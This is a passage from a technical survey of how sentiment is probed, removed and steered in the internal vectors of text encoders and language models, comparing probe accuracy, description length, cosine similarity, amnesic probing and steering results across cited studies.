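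The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to measure. Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information a vector contains, while Hewitt and Liang ask whether the encoder has arranged it so that a modest probe can find it. By the data processing inequality, a vector from an encoder that loses nothing contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, so such encoders can differ only in how easily a probe can find it. The disagreement also affects how much training data to use. As Eger and colleagues point out, Conneau and colleagues wanted plenty of labelled data so that large classifiers wouldn't miss anything, while Hewitt and Liang warned that a powerful classifier with enough data can learn any task.

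*Pareto Probing* trains many probes of different complexity and plots accuracy against complexity to show which vectors do best at each level. Context-free word vectors beat BERT's at every level when the task was identifying parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. That task is too easy to show what context adds, since looking up each English word's tag in a list made from the training data was right 86% of the time. But BERT's vectors did clearly better on full grammatical parsing in four of the five languages tested.

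Ordinary polarity tests are closer to the easy task, so two encoders may tie on SST-2 more because the test is fairly easy than because they encode sentiment equally well.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that two people both have the vectors of 1,600 sentences, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first block of labels at full cost, 1 bit each for two classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block. A label to which the probe gives probability $P$ costs $-\log_2 P$ bits, so good predictions make the next block cheaper. They retrain after every block. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total is

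$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 P_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid\mathbf s_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Here is the calculation for two encoders, with invented losses:

| Labels in the block | Labels already known | Bits per label, encoder A | Bits per label, encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
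| 200 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Total bits** | | **850** | **985** |

The probes predict the last block equally well, so their final accuracies would probably be similar. But sending the labels takes 135 more bits with B's vectors, because the probe needs more labels to learn the pattern. Without a probe, sending the labels would take 1,600 bits. If a probe trained on all 1,600 labels had a loss of 0.42 bits per label, or 672 in total, the remaining 178 bits for A and 313 for B would come from predicting labels before the probe was fully trained.

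Voita and Titov applied this code to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

With the input word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Comparisons based on code length were also steadier. The first layer was more accurate than the second with one seed and less accurate with another, while their code lengths stayed well apart. A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. With the input word vectors, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units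 each to 33 and 49 for real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for random ones.

Description length still depends on the classifier. A badly chosen penalty lengthens the code for the early blocks, so the penalty has to be chosen again after each block, using the labels already sent. *Pareto Probing* objects that the version with weights depends on prior assumptions about which weights are likely. Voita and Titov had 950,000 labelled words for this task, about a hundred times as many labels as MR. With a dataset as small as MR, it makes sense to average the code length over several random orders of the sentences.

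Sentiment results show why the early part of the learning curve matters. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *SentiCSE*, compared plain BERT with a SimCSE version trained on labelled inference pairs:

| Encoder | 2 labelled sentences | 10 labelled sentences | All of SST-2's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.3 | 54.3 | 85.4 |
| SimCSE on BERT | 61.7 | 66.8 | 87.7 |

SimCSE leads by 2.3 points with all the data and by 12.5 points with ten labelled sentences. The small training sizes are a little misleading, because Kim and colleagues used 500 more labelled sentences to decide when to stop training. They also don't say whether they kept the encoder frozen in the tests with few labels.

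### Cosine similarity as a weak reader

Cosine similarity is a much weaker reader than a linear probe. As the first section described, Moghadasi decoded polarity from eleven frozen embedders with up to 91.3% accuracy, although pairs with the same polarity were only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than pairs with opposite polarity. Moghadasi calls this difference the attribute alignment gap:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb E\big[\cos(\mathbf s_i,\mathbf s_j)\mid y_i=y_j\big]-\mathbb E\big[\cos(\mathbf s_i,\mathbf s_j)\mid y_i\neq y_j\big]$$

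The table shows some of the SST-2 results. The retrieval score is mean average precision, for which a random order would score about 50.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Retrieval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe with SIF weighting | 74.7 | 54.4 | 0.024 |
| MiniLM (2021) | 77.4 | 54.8 | 0.015 |
| E5-large (2022) | 89.7 | 72.2 | 0.023 |
| mxbai-large (2024) | 87.0 | 73.0 | 0.064 |
| Arctic-large (2024) | 82.2 | 54.4 | 0.005 |
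| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2025) | 91.3 | 64.3 | 0.029 |
| Harrier-0.6B (2026) | 90.8 | 73.6 | 0.034 |

Moghadasi attributes the small gaps to the small share of the vectors' total variance that polarity accounts for. This share, $\rho$, is measured along the direction from the mean of the negative vectors, $\boldsymbol\mu_-$, to the mean of the positive ones, $\boldsymbol\mu_+$. On SST-2, $\rho$ is 2.4% for MiniLM, 4.3% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 6.6% for Harrier-0.6B and 6.7% for E5-large.

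A short derivation connects the two measures. For vectors of length 1 and equally common classes, expanding the averages gives

$$\text{gap}=\tfrac12\,\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_+-\boldsymbol\mu_-\rVert^2.$$

The distance between the class means contributes a quarter of its square to the variance along that direction, and this contribution equals half the gap. It can't exceed the variance along the direction, which is a share $\rho$ of the total variance. Unit vectors have a total variance of at most 1, so the gap is at most $2\rho$. With a share of 4.3%, the gap can't exceed 0.086, even if the classes are perfectly separable.

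By this measure, polarity is a fairly strong property, one among many. The polarity direction accounts for about 110 times as much of the variance as the average direction in a 2,560-dimensional space, which accounts for 0.04%.

The gap is also a poor way to compare encoders. If an encoder gives all sentences similar vectors, their cosines differ little and the gap is small. E5-large and mxbai-large retrieve sentences of matching polarity almost equally well, although mxbai-large's gap is nearly three times as large. Moghadasi warns about this problem but also states that retrieval follows the gap rather than probe accuracy. The published scores don't support that claim, because retrieval across the eleven encoders correlates slightly more with probe accuracy than with the gap (0.77 versus 0.70 on SST-2, and 0.86 versus 0.82 on MR).

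Cosine similarity predicts labels better when it is used to find a sentence's nearest neighbours than when it ranks the whole dataset, because the nearest-neighbour method uses labels and only local similarity. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, compared this method with linear probes on the internal states of three chat models. The probes outperformed it by 0.18 to 0.23 AUROC at identifying which of 30 characters a model was playing in a dialogue, but by only 0.029 to 0.091 on the five sentiment classes of SST-5. The linear probe may have been weaker than it could have been, because it had about 800 training sentences for roughly 4,000 coordinates and Sun and colleagues used one fixed penalty throughout.

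### A repair and its cost

Moghadasi also trained a small network to make cosine similarity reflect polarity. The network takes the frozen vector, passes it through 256 hidden units and outputs a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. Its contrastive loss uses 4,000 polarity labels to pull sentences with the same label together and push the others apart. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the network raised the gap from 0.029 to 0.393 and the retrieval score from 64.3 to 90.3, but probe accuracy only from 91.3% to 92.9%. In the encoders where Moghadasi measured it, the polarity direction's share of the variance rose to between 85.5% and 96.7%.

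The new vectors lose much of their other information. On a test of general similarity between sentences, the correlation with human ratings (times 100) fell from 82.5 to 42.4 for Harrier-0.6B, and by about as much for the two other encoders tested. Joining the new vector to the original one limited the loss to between 2.4 and 12.0 points.

A simpler method might do nearly as well. We could rank sentences using only the linear probe's predicted labels, putting all those that share the query's label first, in random order. With 91.3% accuracy and balanced classes, this would give a retrieval score of about 84, so the probe's single direction could account for about 20 of the 26 points gained. Moghadasi lists such linear methods among the comparisons not yet made.

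### Do training objectives cause the gap?

Moghadasi argues that contrastive training compresses differences in polarity. Its matching pairs, such as a query and a document, are usually about the same topic, so "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" look like a nearly ideal match. The section on training objectives gave a theoretical reason to expect this compression when matching texts often differ in polarity.

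The main evidence comes from Jina-v5-small, an embedder with separate modes for different tasks. Switching it from retrieval to classification raised its retrieval score from 63.2 to 73.8 and its gap from 0.039 to 0.043, whereas the small network reached 85.1 from the retrieval vectors. Moghadasi infers that the deficit comes from training, not from using the wrong mode. But the network was trained on 4,000 sentiment labels, and the classification mode received none for this test. The labels' larger effect is therefore unsurprising, and the difference doesn't identify what caused the original gap.

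Other results count against the stronger claim that contrastive training compresses polarity. GloVe vectors with SIF weighting, which involve no contrastive training, have a gap of 0.024, within the range of the modern embedders. The gap for topic is similarly small, although contrastive objectives should emphasize topic. A small gap is therefore not evidence that training has suppressed a property.

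Kim and colleagues test this more directly by comparing the same models before and after contrastive training. They measure the rank correlation between two sentences' cosine similarity and whether their polarities match. Unlike the gap, a rank correlation doesn't change if an encoder squeezes all its cosines into a narrow range. On SST-2 it rose from 0.08 to 0.13 for BERT and from 0.05 to 0.11 for RoBERTa, and it also rose on the four other datasets. So contrastive training made cosine similarity reflect polarity slightly more. But the training pairs included contradictions as non-matches, which probably helped, so the result doesn't rule out compression when the pairs only share a topic.

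Kim and colleagues also trained encoders with polarity labels, which raised RoBERTa's correlation on IMDB from 0.06 to 0.77. The training objective can therefore make polarity prominent, but most embedders have no objective that rewards it. It is still unknown whether training on topical pairs makes polarity less prominent. Testing this would require training copies of one model on topical pairs, with and without a filter that removes pairs of opposite polarity, and measuring the rank correlation before and after training.

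### What each reader can establish

A difference of means is another useful way to decode sentiment. Khan and colleagues subtract the average vector of negative training sentences from that of positive ones and treat the result as the sentiment direction. This method falls between cosine similarity and a trained probe because it uses labels but doesn't fit any weights. It therefore has little capacity to learn a rule of its own. If it separates new sentences well, polarity must account for a noticeable shift between the vectors of the two groups.

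The table lists the conclusions that each reader supports, assuming a fair test set and proper training. None of these conclusions shows that a model uses polarity, because showing that requires an intervention.

| Reader | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by cosine similarity | Similarity search will tend to group these sentences by polarity | Similarity search will mix polarities, though a probe may still separate them |
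| Difference of means | The two groups differ along one direction that needs no fitting | Other properties may mask the direction, or the groups may differ in another way |
| Linear probe | Some weighted sum of the coordinates separates the polarities | The vector may still encode polarity non-linearly |
| Small MLP probe, the same for all encoders | A modest non-linear computation is enough | Extraction would take a larger probe or more labels |
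| Strongest available probe | The vector retains at least this much information, though a random encoder's might too | Either the encoder lost information or no one has found a good enough probe |
| Description length, with a stated probe | How quickly that probe finds the pattern as labels accumulate | The pattern is costly for that probe to learn, even if its final accuracy is high |

Only an argument about the encoder itself can prove that polarity is absent. A low gap is particularly easy to misread. Moghadasi found almost no gap for hate speech in Harrier-0.6B, but the probe was also 1.6 points less accurate than always guessing the more common class. The low gap isn't evidence that cosine similarity missed a property, because the probe couldn't detect it either.

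## Whether a model uses the polarity that a probe finds

A model can use the polarity in a vector only if a later stage computes something from that vector. Plain averages of word vectors have no such stage. In a language model, the upper layers process the vectors from the lower ones and eventually produce a word, which may be a verdict such as "positive". A search engine also has a later stage, but it computes cosine similarity, which responds only weakly to polarity.

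*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for a model to use a property by splitting the model into two stages. The encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a vector, and the later stage $c$ turns that vector into the output $c(h(x))$. The later stage uses a property if removing only that property from the vector makes the output worse.

Whether a model uses polarity therefore depends on where we divide its lower layers from its upper layers and on which output we consider. The lower layers may already have used a property that the upper layers no longer use. A model may also use polarity to continue a review but not to name the product under review.

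### Decodable but idle

Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first gives the polarity and its strength, such as 2 for strong praise and −1 for a mild complaint. The second is 1 for a restaurant review and −1 for a film review. The later stage outputs "restaurant" if the second coordinate is positive and "film" if it is negative.

A linear probe decodes polarity perfectly from the first coordinate, but the later stage doesn't use this information. If we set that coordinate to zero in every vector, none of the later stage's answers change.

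Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found much the same in encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained encoders on two sets of sentence pairs of the same size. One set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and the other was a random sample of the training data. They then probed the encoders for tense, and repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table shows the results for an LSTM that averages its hidden states, where guessing scores 50%.

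| Property | Could vary in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this comes from the pre-trained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell to about 63% and was again nearly the same for both versions.

Training doesn't push an encoder to keep or discard a property that never varies, so these results may partly reflect information that training left in place. In Ravichander and colleagues' second experiment, the irrelevant property did vary. The encoder had to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders did the task equally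 well but kept less information about the "c". So an encoder with spare capacity may keep information that its task doesn't require, and polarity could easily be part of it.

### Removing a direction

To test for use, a researcher has to change the vector and see what the later stage does. The simplest change removes the direction that a linear probe found. If $\hat{\mathbf w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

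$$\mathbf s'=\mathbf s-(\mathbf s\cdot\hat{\mathbf w})\,\hat{\mathbf w}.$$

In a language model, the researcher makes this change at one or more layers and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This is a form of ablation, which means removing a component to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Removing one direction seldom removes the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-coordinate example. Let $y$ be 1 or −1, let the vector be $(y,y)$, and suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe is useless on this vector, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate without errors. The removal ruins the later stage's answers if that stage uses the first coordinate, but has no effect if it uses the second.

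Sentiment vectors do show this redundancy. After Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit from Radford and colleagues' network, a new probe lost at most 0.7 points.

Jiang tested the problem on small networks that track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one direction, refitted probes recovered their accuracy in every case tested. On this task and a related one, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, which would normally suggest that they didn't need the property. But when Jiang kept removing directions until probes failed or had lost much of their accuracy, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of network type and task. They lost at most 4% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

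Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a zero from a single removal shows whether the model needed the property. I find the argument much stronger for zeros, which show only that the later stage didn't depend on the removed copy. If removing the first coordinate of $(y,y)$ ruins the later stage's answers, that stage was using $y$, even if it could have used the other copy instead.

### Removing it repeatedly

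Amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues' method, deals with the copies by removing them in turn:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and project its direction out of every vector.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, project out its direction, and continue until no probe beats guessing the commonest class.
3. Run the later stage on the stripped vectors and measure the drop in accuracy.
4. Repeat step 3 with equally many random directions removed instead.
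5. Give the later stage the true labels of the property as extra input, retrain it, and see whether its accuracy recovers. If it doesn't, the removal destroyed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, where the later stage predicts words. The table covers four of their six properties.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
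|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe detected the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

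BERT could see the word it had to predict in the test that produced these scores. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about phrase starts lowered the score by 0.6 points more than random removal did, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.1 points more. So BERT may make slight use of this property when the task is harder, although the property seemed unused in the easier test.

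The first row shows a different problem. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage.

### Steering and the size of the change

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

$$\mathbf s'=\mathbf s+\alpha\,\mathbf v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should shift the output towards praise and a negative one towards blame. Radford and colleagues did something similar in 2017 by fixing the value of the sentiment unit while the network wrote reviews. If the output shifts this way, the later stage responds to the direction. The model may still not rely on the direction for ordinary text, where the value along it may hardly vary.

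Both methods need a control, because any sufficiently large change will disturb a network. Removing $r$ random directions from a $d$-dimensional vector removes an average of $r/d$ of its squared length, which is 0.34% for seven directions and 2,048 coordinates. Removing a direction found from data can take away far more, because a model's vectors are spread very unevenly. In a small Qwen2.5 model, Khan and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance among neutral texts. Removing a direction that overlaps even modestly with that one changes the vector much more than removing a random direction. The control should therefore match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

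In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) collected about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged a model's vectors within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Removing this direction at every layer lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, whereas removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.9 points on average. The random directions match this one only in having length 1, not in how much removing them changes the vectors, although Radwan calls them equally large. Adding the direction steered the Llama and Mistral models but not the Qwen ones, even though Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in accuracy when it was removed.

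### The sentiment direction of 2023

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* was the first thorough study of these questions for sentiment in transformers. It used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that were small for the time. Each prompt filled a template with words of the same sentiment, as in "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and the model had to complete a conclusion about the film.

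They looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Four used only the vectors at the adjectives: the difference between the class means, the difference between the centres of two automatically found clusters, the main direction of variation, and the weights of a logistic regression. The fifth, distributed alignment search, learned the direction that had the most effect on the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

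To test the directions, the researchers paired positive texts with negative ones of the same length and swapped only the component along the direction $\mathbf v$, which has length 1:

$$\mathbf s_A'=\mathbf s_A+\big((\mathbf s_B-\mathbf s_A)\cdot\mathbf v\big)\,\mathbf v$$

The swap keeps the value within the range the model normally produces, whereas steering may push it outside that range. The table shows how often the swap reversed the prediction of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the best layer for each method.

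| How the direction was found | Template sentences | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Main direction of variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The probe's direction clearly affects the model's verdicts, but on real phrases it reversed fewer than a third as many as the direction trained to influence them. A good direction for reading polarity isn't necessarily the best one for changing the answer. Two good probes can also measure different things. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that probes with similar scores could rank the same texts quite differently.

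The researchers then tested removal on a larger Pythia model, using SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere, so the model evidently gathers sentiment information at commas and uses it from there.

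The test included only sentences that the model got right, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The random control helps with this, but it also did not match the size of the change. The researchers also suspected that their direction might be a blend of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event while varying how the sentiment is used.

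### Two Qwen models in 2026

Khan and colleagues' study from November 2026 has the best control for size. It uses the eight emotion directions described earlier in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Probes on the models' full vectors scored 89.1% and 91.3% on SST-2 and 91.7% and 93.5% on tweets, so polarity is easy to decode at the chosen layers.

They steered each model by 5% of the vector's length and measured the change in the log-odds of answering "positive" instead of "negative". For the larger model on SST-2, steering along the difference between the class means changed the log-odds by 2.3, which multiplies the odds by about ten. The most effective of 50 random directions changed them by 0.5. So the model's answer responds far more to the sentiment direction than to a random change of the same size.

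For the removal test, Khan and colleagues used the emotion directions, which together span seven dimensions. Removing all seven from the text's tokens lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models. Removing seven random directions lowered it by less than one point, but it also changed the vectors far less. In the larger model, it changed them by 0.35% of their squared length, compared with 8.10% for the emotion directions. To make the comparison fair, they reduced the emotion removal until it changed the vectors as little as the random removal did.

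| Model and texts | Full emotion removal | Random removal | Emotion removal, reduced to the same size | Excess over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 | 0.78 | 3.17 | 2.39 |
| 3B, tweets | 9.67 | 0.46 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 3B, SST-2 | 4.17 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

(All figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, and small discrepancies come from rounding. For SST-2, the full removal used a different sample of sentences from the other columns.)

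After correction for multiple comparisons, the excess was significant for both models on tweets but for neither on SST-2. The result for the larger model on tweets is borderline, with a corrected p-value of 0.042 and a corrected confidence interval that includes zero. Khan and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory, partly because they had already looked at the tweets.

The matched test compares two small changes, so the table doesn't show that only 1.1 of the 9.67 points were specific to emotion. Squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so in the larger model the reduced version took out only about $\sqrt{0.35/8.10}\approx 0.21$ of the emotion component. Nobody knows how much a random change as large as the full removal would reduce accuracy. Removing about 166 random directions would test this, because it would take away 8.1% of the squared length of a 2,048-dimensional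 vector. Without that comparison, the 9.67 points are an upper limit on the specific effect of full removal, assuming that a random change of that size wouldn't improve accuracy.

On SST-2, the emotion directions captured only 41% to 50% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, so a good deal of polarity probably survived even the full removal. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignore polarity on film reviews. Refitting a probe after the removal would measure how much polarity remained.

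#### When the probe beats the model's own answer

A probe may beat prompting, as in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, because the model has polarity information it doesn't use, but Khan and colleagues' figures suggest two other explanations.

The larger Qwen model answered 81.0% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Khan and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on a single number, the model's preference for "positive" over "negative". This mainly moves the threshold between the two answers, and it raised accuracy to 91.3%, about the same as the probe on the full vector. The model had evidently used the polarity quite well but was biased towards one of the answers.

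For the smaller model on tweets, by contrast, moving the threshold left accuracy at 85.9%, but adding the eight emotion scores raised it to 92.1%. The vectors contained information that the model's answer didn't reflect, although some of the gain may come from learning how this dataset's annotators assign labels. It therefore makes sense to adjust the threshold before drawing conclusions from such a gap.

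### Emotion vectors in a larger model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, which makes the model. They had it write short stories about 171 emotions and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's internal vectors. Then they asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

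Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's activation predicted the model's preferences before any steering. Predictive strength and influence were therefore related, unlike in Elazar and colleagues' study. However, steering added a vector half the typical length of the model's own, ten times Khan and colleagues' largest, and the study measured preferences rather than sentiment classification. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply the model has any subjective experience of emotion.

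### Does removal take out too much?

All these removal tests assume that the direction represents polarity and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when a property has its own coordinates that separate the classes perfectly. A probe that maximizes the margin between the classes will still put some weight on other coordinates if these help with the sentences nearest the boundary.

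The restaurant example shows the consequence. Say most of the praise in the training data is about restaurants, and the probe learns the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1,0)$. A glowing restaurant review has the vector $(2,1)$. Its component along the probe's direction is $2.2$, and removing it leaves

$$(2,1)-2.2\,(0.8,0.6)=(0.24,-0.32).$$

The second coordinate is now negative, so the later stage outputs "film". Removing "polarity" changed the output even though the later stage never used polarity, so someone relying on amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had.

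Kumar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. In one experiment, they trained a sentiment classifier on tweets so that it could not rely on the author's race, then removed race from its vectors by repeated projection. Whenever race and sentiment were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%. Comparing with random directions doesn't catch this error, because random directions are unlikely to overlap much with the correlated feature.

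Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reply that better removal methods remove less unrelated information. They repeated three of the BERT experiments. For detailed parts of speech, removing 765 directions by repeated projection left word prediction accuracy at 14.6%, while removing 765 random directions left it at 4.9%. Because random removal did more harm, the method's own rule counts this as no evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection, which removes one direction per class, took out 45 directions and left accuracy at 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random removal. LEACE, a related method with stronger theoretical guarantees, gave 71.0% and 94.0%. Accuracy also recovered more fully with both newer methods when the researchers gave the true labels back.

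With two classes, mean projection amounts to removing the direction between the class means, and a short argument shows why one step can be enough. Afterwards both classes have the same mean $\boldsymbol\mu$. A linear probe's log loss $\phi_y$ is a convex function of its score, so for each class $y$

$$\mathbb E\big[\phi_y(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf s+b)\mid y\big]\ \ge\ \phi_y(\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\mu+b).$$

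The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every sentence the same score, so no linear probe can have a lower log loss on these vectors. In Jiang's example, the means of the two classes are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and removing the direction between them turns every vector into $(0,0)$. Removing a probe's own direction carries no such guarantee, which is why Jiang's refitted probes recovered. The guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to compute the means. Non-linear information about polarity may remain, and later layers can rebuild polarity from any vectors that the researcher did not change.

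This answers the complaint that repeated projection removes too many directions, but only part of Kumar and colleagues' objection. If most praise is about restaurants, the difference between the class means also partly encodes the restaurant topic. The most direct remedy is to use the same mix of topics for both polarities, ideally in pairs of sentences that differ only in attitude. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying the removal to a classifier known not to use the property and checking that its accuracy stays the same. For polarity, this could be a topic classifier trained only on positive reviews.

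Even a direction with a proven effect can be a mixture of features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into finer features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vector contains decodable polarity | A probe that beats the baselines on new sentences |
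| The model's answer responds to a direction | Steering or swapping along it has more effect than random changes of the same size |
| The model relies on that direction | Removing it costs more accuracy than an equally large random removal |
| The model relies on polarity at that layer | The same, with a removal after which refitted probes fail and which leaves a topic classifier unharmed |
| The model makes no use of polarity at that layer | Refitted linear and non-linear probes fail after the removal, and a test large enough to detect a small drop finds none |
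| Polarity passes through a particular place, such as a comma | Removing or swapping it only there changes the answer |
| The model has polarity information that its answer doesn't reflect | A probe beats the model's answer even after an adjustment of the threshold |
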